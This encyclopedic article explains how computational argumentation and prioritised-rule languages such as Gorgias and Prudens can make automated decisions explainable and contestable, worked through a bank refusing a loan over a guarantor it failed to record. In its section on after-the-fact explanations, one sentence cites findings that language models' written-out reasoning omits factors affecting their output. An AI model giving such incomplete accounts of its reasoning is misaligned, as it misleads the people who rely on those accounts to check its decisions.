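# Explainable and Contestable Machine Learning with Argumentation-Based Policy Languages

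## What it means to explain and to contest an automated decision

Explainable and contestable machine learning is an area of artificial intelligence (AI) research that aims to make automated decisions that people can understand and challenge. Machine learning programs learn from past examples how to make decisions, and banks, employers and schools use them to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and which students have cheated in an exam. Many of these programs are black boxes, meaning an outsider can observe the inputs and outputs but nothing in between. Some researchers propose systems that would instead hold their decision rules as a policy, a readable set of if-then rules with priorities, and reach each decision by weighing arguments for and against it. The techniques come from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments and conflicts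 between them.

### A refused loan

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a loan. She has a sufficient income, a short credit history and a guarantor, someone who has promised to repay the loan if she cannot. She named the guarantor on the form, but the bank failed to record this. The bank's system behaves as if it followed three rules. A sufficient income is a reason to grant the loan. A short credit history is a reason to refuse, and it outweighs the income. A guarantor is a reason to grant the loan, and it outweighs the short credit history. Since the system has no guarantor on record, it refuses the loan.

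Suppose that the system is a black box and the bank sends the applicant a list of the features that influenced the decision. LIME, a common method for producing such lists, queries the model on many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a linear formula to the results, which gives every feature a weight. Short credit history has the largest weight, which is negative, and income has the next largest, which is positive. Both entries are accurate, and neither gives her anything to dispute, because her history really is short. She needs to know that a guarantor would have overridden the short history and that the bank has recorded her as having none. A linear formula can't represent that override because it only adds up separate weights. If the bank sends the whole list, "no guarantor" may appear further down, and she might spot the mistake there, but she would recognize it from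 the recorded value, not the weight.

A list of feature weights can also look wrong without giving the applicant grounds to contest her refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, discuss an applicant for whom LIME gives the requested amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money improved the chance of approval. They grant that she is right to expect the opposite. They then prove that if LIME samples the features independently and its formula fits closely enough (with a mean squared error smaller than the variance of that one feature's contribution), the model's probability estimate is wrong for at least one possible application near hers. Her own refusal can still be correct, and since most models err somewhere, the bank has little reason to change its decision.

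A counterfactual explanation, which gives a change to the input that would have changed the output, can be true without revealing a mistake in the decision. "With two more years of credit history you would have got the loan" helps an applicant who accepts the decision to work towards a better one, which researchers call recourse. It does not correct any mistake the bank made. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a mortgage applicant whom a bank refuses because its figures on her debts are wrong. The right counterfactual would expose the error, but many others are equally true and nothing ensures that she receives that one. They recommend the simpler approach of showing her the record and asking whether it is correct. This works well for a false entry, but a missing guarantor is harder to notice because the record looks complete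 to anyone who does not know the rule that makes a guarantor relevant.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

An explanation describes how or why a decision came about, while a justification shows that the decision meets the norms that apply to it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites a definition in which an explanation answers how the system arrived at its prediction and a justification answers why we should believe the prediction is correct. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process.

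The bank can give the applicant a full and truthful explanation (short history, no guarantor on file, history outweighs income) and still have no justification for the refusal, because its own rules favour applicants with a guarantor. A bank might also justify a refusal without explaining it, by pointing to heavy debts when the model in fact relied on the applicant's postcode.

Researchers disagree about how much explanation and justification differ. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which draws on legal scholarship, treats an explanation as one part of a justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) follows the researchers Henin and Le Métayer, who hold that the two differ in kind. According to *Computational argumentation* (Dietz, Kakas and Michael, 2024), the legal theorists Rotolo and Sartor model both in formal argumentation and find the difference pragmatic rather than structural.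 If they are right, one set of arguments could serve either purpose, which would suit a system that decides by argument. Those arguments would still justify a decision only as far as the underlying policy is sound. In the loan example, the argument for refusal holds only if the guarantor is left out.

### Reversing a decision or intervening throughout

A contestation is a challenge to a decision, made by someone entitled to challenge it, on grounds that the decision maker must assess. It must also be able to change the decision. A complaints form that nobody has to answer does not qualify. European data protection law includes a right to contest certain automated decisions, but researchers disagree about how broadly to define "contest".

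On the narrow account, contesting means getting a past decision reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision contestable when it is wrong by the decision maker's own standards. A bank's decision is normatively contestable if it misjudges whether the applicant would repay, as when it refuses someone who would have. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision that the applicant's true features warrant. Let x be those features and x̃ the features on record. Let d be the decision that follows from the true probability of repayment and the bank's chosen threshold, and d̂ the decision that the bank's model gives. The refusal is epistemically contestable when d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). In the loan case, x includes a guarantor and x̃ does not. The definition takes the bank's threshold as given, so an applicant who only thinks the bank is too cautious has no claim under it.

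Huang and Grote consider a decision contestable if the applicant receives information that she can use as a basis for demanding that the bank revoke it. The information only has to be enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the refusal, so a copy of the guarantor's signed promise would suffice. They also stress that the relationship is adversarial, since a bank may prefer that its errors stay hidden.

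Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, take a broad view of contestability. From a systematic review of papers published between 2016 and 2021, they derive a design framework in which a contestable system stays open to human intervention throughout its life. The framework includes five system features: built-in safeguards, controls for correcting or overriding a decision, explanations (which should include a justification), channels for requesting human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also sets out six practices for the people who build and run the system. These start before the system exists, with safeguards in the planning and open argument with stakeholders about data and modelling choices, and also include quality checks before and after launch, user training and third-party oversight. A tenants' association could thus object to the rule on short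 credit histories before the bank had refused anyone. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found similar breadth in the submissions they analysed. Some of the submitters wanted the grounds for a challenge to include training data, decision rules, the way an organisation deploys a system and its effects on whole groups.

Huang and Grote explicitly reject the broad account. They think it mixes defending the use of a model on a whole population with helping one person with one decision, and these tasks call for different information. They have a point, since validation reports would contain nothing about the loan applicant's guarantor. But suppose the rule on short histories excludes recent immigrants who have always paid their debts abroad. On the narrow account, each of them can demand that the bank revoke her own refusal, but the rule itself is a separate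 matter of justification, where the bank and its developers bear the burden of proof and experts do much of the checking. An applicant who discovers what is wrong with the rule would reasonably want to contest the rule as well.

### Correcting one case or correcting the rule

Contestability is local when a successful challenge changes only the decision being challenged. The bank enters the guarantor, runs the application again and grants the loan, but keeps the same rules for later applicants. With global contestability, the challenge also changes the rules for later cases. For example, the applicant might argue that a short credit history should not count against someone with ten years of punctual rent payments. If the bank agrees, it adds a rule to that effect and gives it priority over the rule on short histories. Later applicants with such a record also benefit, even if they would never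 have complained.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) formally defines global contestability. A method must provide a mechanism M that people can read and that faithfully represents how the method decides. The method is globally contestable if contesting some aspect of M over one case x can lead to an updated mechanism M′ that improves the method's performance on other cases from the same distribution, by a measure fixed in advance. A change that only spreads a mistake to later cases therefore does not count. The definition doesn't specify who picks the measure, so a bank that counts defaults and a regulator that counts wrongful refusals could disagree over whether the rent rule improved anything.

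Even the lost guarantor can lead to a global change. The bank could add a condition to the rule on short histories so that it applies only after staff have asked about a guarantor.

### Explanations after the fact and rules one can read

Global contestability requires something that people can change. Analysts apply LIME and most counterfactual methods to a finished model, and the resulting explanations are not part of that model, so deleting a feature from an explanation does not change the model. The explanation may also be false. *Explaining Explanations in AI* relays a warning from the researcher Lipton that after-the-fact methods can attribute a decision to an irrelevant feature, or to one that is more acceptable than the real reason. The reasoning that large language models write out before an answer has a similar weakness: Dejl and colleagues cite findings that it omits factors that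 affect the output.

The explanation of a policy's decision consists of the rules that applied to the case and the priorities that settled the conflict between them. The system computes its decision from those same rules. Dejl and colleagues describe such explanations as faithful by construction. The applicant would read that the short-history rule prevailed because the record contained no guarantor, and would know which fact to correct.

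Such faithfulness covers only the step from rules and facts to the decision. The rules may still be bad or the facts wrong. Where a language model has generated the arguments, as in Dejl and colleagues' own system, the explanation does not show why the model generated those arguments rather than others.

### Human-centric AI

Much of the work on argumentation policies belongs to a wider programme called human-centric AI. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, use the term for systems that act as companions or peers of their users, work in ways compatible with human thinking, and support people's natural abilities instead of replacing them. Their list of eight characteristics includes a human in the loop, continuous learning from experience, and accountability, described as "Explainable, contestable, and debatable operation and behavior". They place adherence to human moral values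 above the whole list. They also say these systems should offer satisficing answers instead of searching for optimal ones. A satisficing answer strikes an acceptable balance between several criteria, and the system can adapt it when new information shows it to be wrong.

They propose argumentation as the underlying logic for such systems, in the role that classical logic has for computer science. In argumentation, a new fact can defeat a conclusion, as news of the guarantor defeats the refusal, whereas in classical logic a valid conclusion stands however many premises one adds. They also rely on the psychologists Mercier and Sperber, who concluded from repeated experiments that people reach and defend conclusions through arguments. This is a fair reason to expect that people will find arguments easy to follow, but a weaker reason to expect good decisions, since Mercier and Sperber describe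 human argument as motivated thinking in defence of one's own position.

The programme focuses mainly on the user. At the bank, the user is a loan officer, and an assistant that suits the officer perfectly could still leave the applicant with an unexplained refusal. For contestation, the human at the centre has to be the person affected by the decision, in this case the applicant.

### The case for argumentation

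Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, argue that current AI is too static for contestation. In their account, a contestable system needs a model that turns inputs into decisions, a method for explaining those decisions, the ability to assess the grounds of a challenge, and a method of redress, which revises the decision process when the challenge succeeds. The challenger, who may be a person or another program, needs a way to produce grounds, and the two sides need a way to exchange explanations and objections in a dialogue.

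A person can challenge an automated decision by objecting to the output for a particular input, to the reasoning that led to it, or to the model as a whole. Strictly, only the first kind of challenge requires no explanation, since an applicant can protest against a refusal whatever the reason. In one loan example, a bank lends only to people in continuous employment, and its rules treat career breaks as interrupting that employment. A list of features would show a parent that career breaks counted against her, while the rules would show her that the bank treats parental leave as a gap in employment. She could then challenge that rule as biased, and redress could be an exception to it.

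The lost guarantor case fits this scheme badly. Leofante and colleagues set challenges to inputs aside as trivial, because correcting an input requires no change to the model. The correction is trivial for the bank, but the applicant still has to find out that the input is wrong, and *Record Sufficiency* points out that nobody can contest an input or a rule that was never recorded. The bank would have to log that it assumed there was no guarantor.

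The reasons for choosing argumentation correspond to the parts of the scheme. Researchers can already extract explanations from a network of arguments, for instance as dispute trees that lay out attacks and replies. They also have methods for revising such networks and repairing the knowledge behind them, and formal dialogues in which two parties try to persuade each other or pool what they know. Argumentation is attractive for the loan case because one format serves all these purposes. The applicant's evidence enters as an argument against the refusal, in the same form as the bank's rules, and the system can compute whether the refusal still holds.

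Leofante and colleagues call argumentation "ideally and uniquely suited" to contestable AI, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. It consists largely of separate methods for separate parts, and they acknowledge that combining these into a complete system will take considerable engineering and that other logical techniques could help. One of their own examples of contesting a whole model, a system named FIND, doesn't use argumentation. Its users look at word clouds for the neurons of a text classifier and disable the unwanted neurons. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to work without them.

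The legal scholar Sarra, whose work Alfrink and colleagues review, doubts that a machine can handle a contestation. Sarra argues that computation can show how a decision came about, but that a proper reply has to address why, which takes an exchange between people. Full automation could not meet this objection, but an argumentation system could by preparing the exchange for a loan officer with the authority to change the outcome.

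Algocate, an earlier tool by Henin and Le Métayer, generates evidence for and against a decision from explicit norms. Freiesleben and colleagues note that it is hard to put into practice because it requires a complete logical specification of the norms and an ordering of arguments by strength. A bank with three rules can order them quickly, but a bank with three hundred has to settle which rule takes priority in each possible conflict, or accept that the policy will leave some applicants with good arguments on both sides and no decision.

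## How arguments, attacks and priorities settle a decision

When a policy supplies good arguments both for granting a loan and for refusing it, the system needs a method for deciding which arguments stand. Most such methods build on a theory by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) sets out to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In this theory, an argument stands if one can defend it against every counterargument, however many arguments the other side has.

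### Dung's framework

An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs (a, b), each meaning that a attacks b. The framework leaves out what the arguments are about, so one can draw it as a graph with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. The set defends an argument if its members together attack all of that argument's attackers. Dung calls a conflict-free set admissible if it defends all its members, and researchers who work on policies often call such a set acceptable. The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to defend.

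A framework can have many admissible sets, and Dung defined several ways of selecting among them, known as semantics. A preferred set is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A stable set is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. A complete set is admissible and contains every argument it defends. The grounded set is the smallest complete set, and it contains only what a very cautious reasoner would accept. Every framework has exactly one grounded set and at least one preferred set, though either may be empty. Some frameworks have no stable set, such as one whose only argument attacks itself.

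Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. We can compute the grounded set of a finite framework by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until a step adds nothing, which always happens eventually. The first step gives the arguments that nothing attacks, and each later step adds the arguments that the current set defends.

### The loan decision by hand

The bank's policy can produce three arguments about the applicant:

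- A1: she has a sufficient income, so approve.
- A2: she has a short credit history, so refuse. This is stronger than A1.
- A3: she has a short credit history and a guarantor, so approve. This is stronger than A2.

Arguments for approval conflict with arguments for refusal, and a weaker argument cannot attack a stronger one. A2 therefore attacks A1, and A3 attacks A2.

While the bank has no guarantor on record, A3 is missing a premise, so the framework contains only A1 and A2, with one attack, (A2, A1). Nothing attacks A2, so F(∅) = {A2}. The set {A2} does not defend A1, so F({A2}) = {A2} and the process stops. The grounded set is {A2}, and the system refuses the loan.

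Once the bank enters the guarantor, the framework has three arguments and the attacks (A2, A1) and (A3, A2). Only A3 has no attackers, so F(∅) = {A3}. Since A3 attacks A2, it defends A1, and F({A3}) = {A1, A3}. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded set is {A1, A3}. Both arguments support approval, and the applicant gets her loan. A1's return after its attacker is defeated is called reinstatement.

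The calculation also shows a flaw in the policy. A3 does not mention income, so an applicant with a short history, a guarantor and no income would get a loan under A3 alone. A loan officer who reads the rules can see this and add an income condition to A3.

### Arguments about which argument is stronger

Dung's framework takes the attacks as given, while structured argumentation derives them from the content of the arguments. Dietz and colleagues describe a structured framework as a triple ⟨As, C, ≻⟩. As is a set of argument schemes, which are general patterns that link premises to a position, such as "short credit history, so refuse". Filling in a scheme with the facts of a case gives an argument. C is a conflict relation, which records which positions are incompatible, and ≻ is a priority relation between schemes. Conflicts are fixed, but priorities can depend on the context. An argument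 can defend against a conflicting one as long as it does not have lower priority. (Some other frameworks use numerical strengths instead of priorities.)

If priorities depend on context, people can disagree about them too. Gorgias, an argumentation system that has been freely available since 2003, treats a priority as the conclusion of a further argument. As Kakas, Moraitis and Spanoudakis (2018) explain in *GORGIAS*, object-level arguments support decisions or beliefs, and priority arguments support claims that one rule is stronger than another. In simplified notation, the loan policy becomes:

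- r1: income ⇒ approve
- r2: short history ⇒ refuse
- r3: short history, guarantor ⇒ approve
- p1: ⇒ r2 > r1
- p2: ⇒ r3 > r2

Nothing stands to the left of the arrow in p1 and p2 because these priorities hold unconditionally.

Gorgias compares composite arguments, which are sets of object-level rules and priority rules. One composite argument attacks another if they conflict and the attacker is at least as strong. Roughly, if the target contains a priority that favours one of its rules over one of the attacker's, the attacker must also contain a priority that favours one of its rules over one of the target's. Without a guarantor, {r2, p1} attacks {r1}, and {r1} cannot attack back because it contains no priority. With a guarantor, {r3, p2} attacks {r2, p1} successfully because p1 compares r2 only with r1, not with r3.

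Suppose the bank learns that the guarantor has defaulted on a loan of his own. It might add p3: guarantor in default ⇒ r2 > r3. Because p2 favours approval and p3 favours refusal, the arguments for the two outcomes can counter each other, and the case is undecided. The bank can settle it by adding a higher-order priority, c1: ⇒ p3 > p2, which makes refusal win. The applicant could dispute c1, perhaps because the guarantor defaulted twenty years ago and has since repaid everything. If the bank accepted this, it would add a further priority with that condition.

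Kakas and colleagues build such levels in a shopping example. A user prefers cheap meat, which leaves pork and chicken. The user prefers pork in winter but chicken if it is local. These preferences conflict when local chicken is available in winter, so a final priority ranks origin above season. The user only has to state which options they prefer in which scenarios, and a tool called Gorgias-B turns these statements into priority rules. *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* extends Dung's abstract theory in a similar way, by adding arguments that express preferences between other arguments.

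Gorgias can also make assumptions about facts that are missing from the record. *Application Level Explanations for Argumentation-based Decision Making* gives the example of someone who is short of money and wonders whether to buy a bag. One argument against buying it rests on the premise that she does not need it urgently. Gorgias can defend the purchase by assuming that she does need it urgently, and its explanation lists this assumption as something to verify.

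This feature would help with the lost guarantor. If the bank declared "has a guarantor" a permissible assumption, Gorgias would find an acceptable case for approval that depended on it, and someone would have a reason to ask the applicant whether they have one. But the bank would have to anticipate that this fact might be missing.

### Plausible conclusions, definite conclusions and dilemmas

Dietz and colleagues call a conclusion plausible if an acceptable set of arguments supports it. They call it definite if, in addition, no acceptable set supports a contrary conclusion. In the loan case, the definite conclusion changes from refusal to approval when the bank enters the guarantor.

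If the bank had never ranked income against credit history, A1 and A2 would attack each other. Approval and refusal would both be plausible, and neither would be definite. Dung illustrates this kind of dilemma with a puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican (so presumably not a pacifist) and a Quaker (so presumably a pacifist). The puzzle has two preferred sets, one for each conclusion, and its grounded set is empty. A dilemma differs from an abstention, in which no rule applies to the case.

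Gorgias returns every option that has an acceptable case, along with the arguments for it, and does not choose between them. Dietz and colleagues defend this as a softer form of rationality, in which several opposing decisions can each be reasonable. This approach suits their example of an assistant that helps a user judge a restaurant from its reviews. In their medical example, a doctor left with several possible diseases looks for further symptoms that would favour one of them. A bank can likewise ask for another document or pass the case to a loan officer. If the bank instead refuses everyone whose case ends in a dilemma, it is applying a priority that is not in its written policy, and an applicant would have good grounds to challenge that.

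The choice of semantics can also decide a case. Suppose a missed payment is an objection to approving a loan, and two letters from the applicant's old bank excuse it. According to one, she had already closed the account; according to the other, the account was open but she had a payment holiday. The letters contradict each other, so they attack each other as well as the objection. Each letter belongs to a different preferred set, and both sets include the argument for approval. The grounded set is empty because every argument has an attacker. A bank that used preferred sets would grant the loan, while one that used the grounded set would reach no decision.

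The grounded and preferred sets can differ only when the graph has a cycle of attacks, as *ArgRE* (2026) notes in a study of agents that negotiate software requirements. In its scenario with cycles, the requirements reached 86.2% compliance coverage with preferred sets and priorities and 78.3% with the grounded set, though on only five cases. The original loan policy has no cycles, so the applicant's result is the same with either.

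### Classical logic and expert systems

Suppose the bank wrote its first two rules as classical implications, so that a sufficient income implies approval and a short history implies no approval. An applicant with both would produce a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. To avoid this, the bank would have to write the exceptions into the approval rule, so that it approves applicants who have a sufficient income and either a longer history or a guarantor. It would have to rewrite that rule for each new exception. It would also need to know whether the applicant has a guarantor, because a blank field doesn't prove either answer.

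When the guarantor field is blank, an argumentation system leaves out A3. This makes the system practical when information is incomplete, but it can also lead to a definite refusal for an applicant whose guarantor was not recorded.

In classical logic, new premises never remove a conclusion. Other logics had already dropped this principle, and Dung showed that several of them, including Reiter's default logic, are special forms of argumentation. Dietz and colleagues cite later work showing that classical reasoning is also a limiting case of argumentation.

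They also contrast argumentation with the medical expert systems of the early decades of AI, which they say tried to define each disease by strict rules that required complete information and had to be free of contradictions. An argument from symptoms to a disease only makes the disease a candidate, so the same symptoms can support several diseases, and developers can add knowledge piece by piece. The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because MYCIN, the best-known such expert system, attached a certainty factor to each rule and could weigh evidence for and against a diagnosis.

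### How much computation a decision takes

*Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) summarizes how hard it is to determine whether an argument belongs to at least one set of a certain kind, or to every such set.

| Semantics | In at least one set? | In every set? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
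| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

A program can solve a P-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the framework. For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. For a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a counterexample that proves the answer is no. Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder than both. One example is deciding whether an argument is in every preferred set. A program has to rule out any preferred set that lacks the argument, and even checking that a single set is preferred is coNP-complete.

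Gorgias looks for an admissible set that supports an option. Every admissible set is part of some preferred set, so on a given framework this search is the NP-complete problem in the table. Constructing the framework can add more computation, because composite arguments are sets of rules and n rules have 2ⁿ subsets. These are worst cases, and a policy with few conflicts may need far less computation.

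Some rules can generate endless chains of arguments. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) covers infinite frameworks in which each argument has finitely many attackers. A program can confirm that an argument is in the grounded set after finitely many steps, but it may run forever if the argument is not in the set. No algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A bank can avoid this problem by keeping its policy finite and free of such chains.

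### Is argumentation a calculus for human-centric AI?

Dietz and colleagues liken argumentation to classical logic and call it a calculus, and the formal half of their case is that it can reproduce many other logics. This shows that the framework is general, but not which conclusions a developer should draw. Classical logic has one standard account of what follows from a set of premises. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, however, that formal argumentation has several competing norms. The two letters about the missed payment show that these norms can lead to different decisions. For the analogy to hold, developers would have to agree on one semantics, or at least state which one they use.

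The other half of the case is psychological and rests on Mercier and Sperber's theory that people reason by arguing. The theory fits well-known results such as those from the Wason selection task, in which people must work out how to test an abstract rule of the form "if p then q". Most do badly alone, but groups who discuss the problem do much better. Mercier and Sperber also hold that every argument ultimately rests on an intuitive judgement that its conclusion follows from its premises. None of this implies that people accept the arguments that are acceptable under Dung's semantics, but several experiments have directly tested whether they do.

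### Do people judge arguments as the semantics predict?

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, studied how people judge an argument when a second argument attacks it and a third attacks the second. The loan case with a guarantor has the same structure. In one of their examples, the first argument is that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. The second is that Alex had the battery changed today, so it is working. The third is that the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. Participants' confidence in the first conclusion fell after the second argument and rose again after the third, but not to its original level.

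Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, found the same incomplete recovery in a larger sample. On a seven-point scale, 103 participants rated the first conclusion 5.61 on average at the start and 5.21 after the reply. Presenting all the arguments at once made little difference to the final rating. One possible explanation is that hearing one objection prompts people to think of others. Dung's semantics cannot represent this lingering doubt, since A1 is either in the grounded set or not. That seems an advantage for an applicant who has fully answered an objection.

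In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren compared people's judgements of arguments in plain English with the results of a formal theory that includes preferences. The judgements matched the theory in most cases.

Researchers can compare the semantics by using attacks that form cycles. Rahwan and colleagues found that a defended argument recovered about as well when its two defenders contradicted each other as when they did not, which favours preferred sets over the grounded set. Guillaume and colleagues gave 130 students short texts with conflicting claims. In one, a 1972 encyclopedia calls amylase an enzyme and a 2006 article denies it. Two studies from 2011 then correct the article, but one concludes that the enzyme is biologically active and the other that it is inactive. The students drew the attacks between the claims and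 marked each claim as accepted, rejected or undecided, first alone, then as a group, then alone again. After discussion they drew 80% of the attacks the researchers had intended, up from 64%. Preferred semantics predicted 68.0% of their final verdicts and grounded semantics 49.2%, compared with 33% for guessing.

CF2, a less familiar semantics, did best, at 72.4%. It works through the graph in the direction of the attacks. Where arguments form a cycle, it chooses as many of them as it can without a conflict, even if they cannot defend themselves, and discards whatever they attack. Its lead over preferred semantics came from two arguments in a single text. Of the students' 50 final verdicts on those arguments, 28 agreed with CF2, 6 with preferred semantics and 16 with neither. Some students may also have followed their group rather than their own judgement.

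The ranking of the semantics changed with harder material. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, asked 61 students to search for treasure on an imaginary island whose inhabitants accuse one another of lying. The students judged arguments from twelve frameworks and could see the graphs. CF2 predicted 75.5% of their verdicts, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%. Grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, which may explain its good result, since anyone who ticked "undecided" when in doubt would mostly agree with it. Of the 49 students who answered coherently, 22 fitted that pattern. For the other 27, CF2 was clearly more accurate than grounded semantics, at 79.8% against 73.1%.

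The success of CF2 is awkward for the calculus thesis, because Dietz and colleagues define acceptability by the ability to answer every counterargument, and CF2 drops that requirement. A bank that adopted CF2 to match human intuition could leave an applicant's objection unanswered and still uphold the refusal. One remedy is a better semantics, such as the variant SCF2 that Cramer and van der Torre propose in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*. According to Dietz and colleagues, SCF2 is the first to satisfy two principles suggested by the experiments. The problem does not arise for policies without cycles, because CF2 then accepts exactly the arguments in the grounded set.

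Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues question whether such data should count for or against a semantics. If a semantics is a norm for good reasoning, people who depart from it may be making mistakes. Someone who values argumentation for its rigour can defend a semantics this way, but Dietz and colleagues are much less able to, because they recommend argumentation for its resemblance to human thinking.

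Their own answer, Cognitive Argumentation, builds principles from the study of human reasoning into the formal framework. These principles are meant to govern which arguments come to mind in a given situation and how strong each one is. On this view, we should expect people's judgements to differ from the results of a bare graph of attacks, because the graph leaves out most of what people bring to a problem. The approach is reasonable, but researchers could use it to explain away any result if they chose the principles after seeing the data. A fair test would fix the principles in advance and use them to predict new judgements. In *Computational Argumentation and Cognition* (Dietz, Kakas and Michael, 2021), the same researchers list the link between human reasoning and computational argumentation as an open empirical question, and ask how to design experiments in which people reveal their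 own reasons without bias from the set-up.

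## Writing decision policies as prioritised rules

Someone has to write a bank's policy in a formal language before a computer can apply it, and applicants can contest its rules only if they can understand them. Prudens is one of the simplest languages for this purpose. Markos and Michael (2022) present it as a language for cognitive assistants, which are programs that help people with everyday decisions.

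### The parts of a Prudens policy

The smallest unit is an atom, a statement such as `short_history` that can be true or false. A literal is an atom or its negation. Prudens marks negation with a minus sign, so `-approve` means that the bank should not approve the loan. A rule has a name, a body of one or more literals, and a head, which is the literal that the body supports. The loan policy needs three rules:

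- `R1 :: income_ok implies approve`
- `R2 :: short_history implies -approve`
- `R3 :: short_history, guarantor implies approve`

The comma in R3 means "and". A later rule takes priority over every earlier rule it conflicts with, so R2 outranks R1 and R3 outranks R2. The policy writer doesn't have to state these priorities separately.

The context is the set of literals that the bank holds about one case. For the applicant whose guarantor the bank failed to record, it is {income_ok, short_history}. Prudens makes an open-world assumption, so it treats an atom missing from the context as unknown, not false. If the bank had learned that she had no guarantor, the context would also contain `-guarantor`. Many databases instead make a closed-world assumption and treat whatever is missing as false.

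The bank refuses the applicant either way, but the open-world assumption lets it distinguish cases where it knows there is no guarantor from cases where it never found out. The bank loses this distinction if its software writes `-guarantor` for every blank field.

In *A Coachable Parser of Natural Language Advice*, Ioannou and Michael use several other features of Prudens. Rules can contain variables, so one rule can cover many people or objects. A # sign declares a conflict between two rule heads that are not each other's negation, such as approving an application and sending it to a loan officer. Rules can also call short JavaScript functions that return true or false. A bank could use such a function to compare an income with a threshold, but anyone reading the policy would then have to read the function too.

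### From a context to a decision

In the three-rule policy, no rule depends on the conclusion of another, so the system only has to find the rules whose bodies hold and follow the last one. With {income_ok, short_history}, R1 and R2 apply, and the result is `-approve` because R2 comes later. Once the bank adds `guarantor`, all three rules apply and R3 gives `approve`.

An applicant with a long credit history and no recorded income matches none of the rules, so the system abstains. If the bank wants to refuse such applicants, it can put `R0 :: application implies -approve` at the top of the list, where every other rule outranks it. The default is then part of the written policy and open to dispute.

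Inference takes more steps when rules form chains. Suppose the bank puts three rules in front of R1 to work out whether an income is sufficient:

- `C1 :: payslip implies income_ok`
- `C2 :: contract_ended implies unemployed`
- `C3 :: unemployed implies -income_ok`

Michael's *Cognitive Reasoning and Learning Mechanisms* gives a formal, step-by-step account of inference with prioritised rules. A scene assigns each atom the value true, false or unspecified, and the first scene contains only the context. At each step, the system finds the rules whose bodies are true in the current scene. It drops any rule whose head contradicts the context, and any rule that conflicts with another applicable rule over which it has no priority. The next scene consists of the context and the heads of the remaining rules. The process normally ends when the scene stops changing.

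Take an applicant with the context {payslip, contract_ended}:

1. C1 gives `income_ok` and C2 gives `unemployed`.
2. C3 now applies and overrides C1, which gives `-income_ok`. R1 also applies, because `income_ok` was still true in the previous scene, and gives `approve`.
3. R1 no longer applies, so `approve` disappears. Nothing changes after this, and the system abstains.

The approval in step 2 was provisional. Michael describes this kind of reasoning as jumping to conclusions and then thinking twice. Because an approval can be withdrawn in a later step, a bank has to wait for the final scene before it sends any letters.

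Facts in the context always override rules. If a clerk had entered `income_ok` directly, C3 could not have removed it. An applicant therefore cannot overturn a recorded fact by proposing a new rule. Michael notes that a developer can easily simulate disputes over facts. For instance, the bank could record that a credit agency reported a missed payment, and use a rule to infer that the applicant missed one. A later rule about a bank statement could then override that inference.

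If a policy has n rules with at most b literals in each body, one step takes at most about n × b lookups. As long as no rule depends on its own conclusion, the process needs at most d steps, where d is the length of the longest chain, so the running time grows as n × b × d. In the example, the longest chain runs from `contract_ended` through `unemployed` and `income_ok` to `approve`, so it takes three steps. A policy with 300 rules, five literals per body and chains of four would need about 6,000 lookups, which is negligible. This estimate is for rules without variables. A rule with k variables can have up to mᵏ instances when there are m objects. Rules that feed back into one another can make the process cycle through the same scenes, but Michael's mechanism limits the number of steps.

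The system defends a conclusion only against the rules that apply at the current step. This is much faster than searching for an acceptable set of arguments, which can be an NP-complete problem. Michael concedes that such shallow reasoning can miss an inference and expects people to compensate by adding rules.

### Reading an explanation off the result

The reason for the applicant's refusal is R2 together with the fact that triggered it, her short credit history. If she asks why her income did not secure the loan, the system can show that R1 also applied but that R2 conflicts with it and has priority.

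To show what would change the decision, the system can search for rules that support approval and outrank R2 but have an unmet premise. Only R3 qualifies, and its only unmet premise is `guarantor`. This tells the applicant that a guarantor would have secured the loan and that the bank has none on record. The system can also search for ways to stop R2 from applying, which would show that R1 would have decided the case if the applicant's credit history had been longer.

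In a larger policy, the system should test each such change by running the policy again, because a new fact might also trigger a stronger rule for refusal. It could then list unknown premises before false ones, because an unknown premise may already be true and the applicant would only need to correct the record, whereas she would have to work towards meeting one that is really false.

Some systems give only part of this explanation. *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* (Markos, Thoma and Michael, 2022) tests a learning program that returns the rules supporting its prediction. A developer would have to add the defeated rules and the missing premises, though both are easy to compute from the policy.

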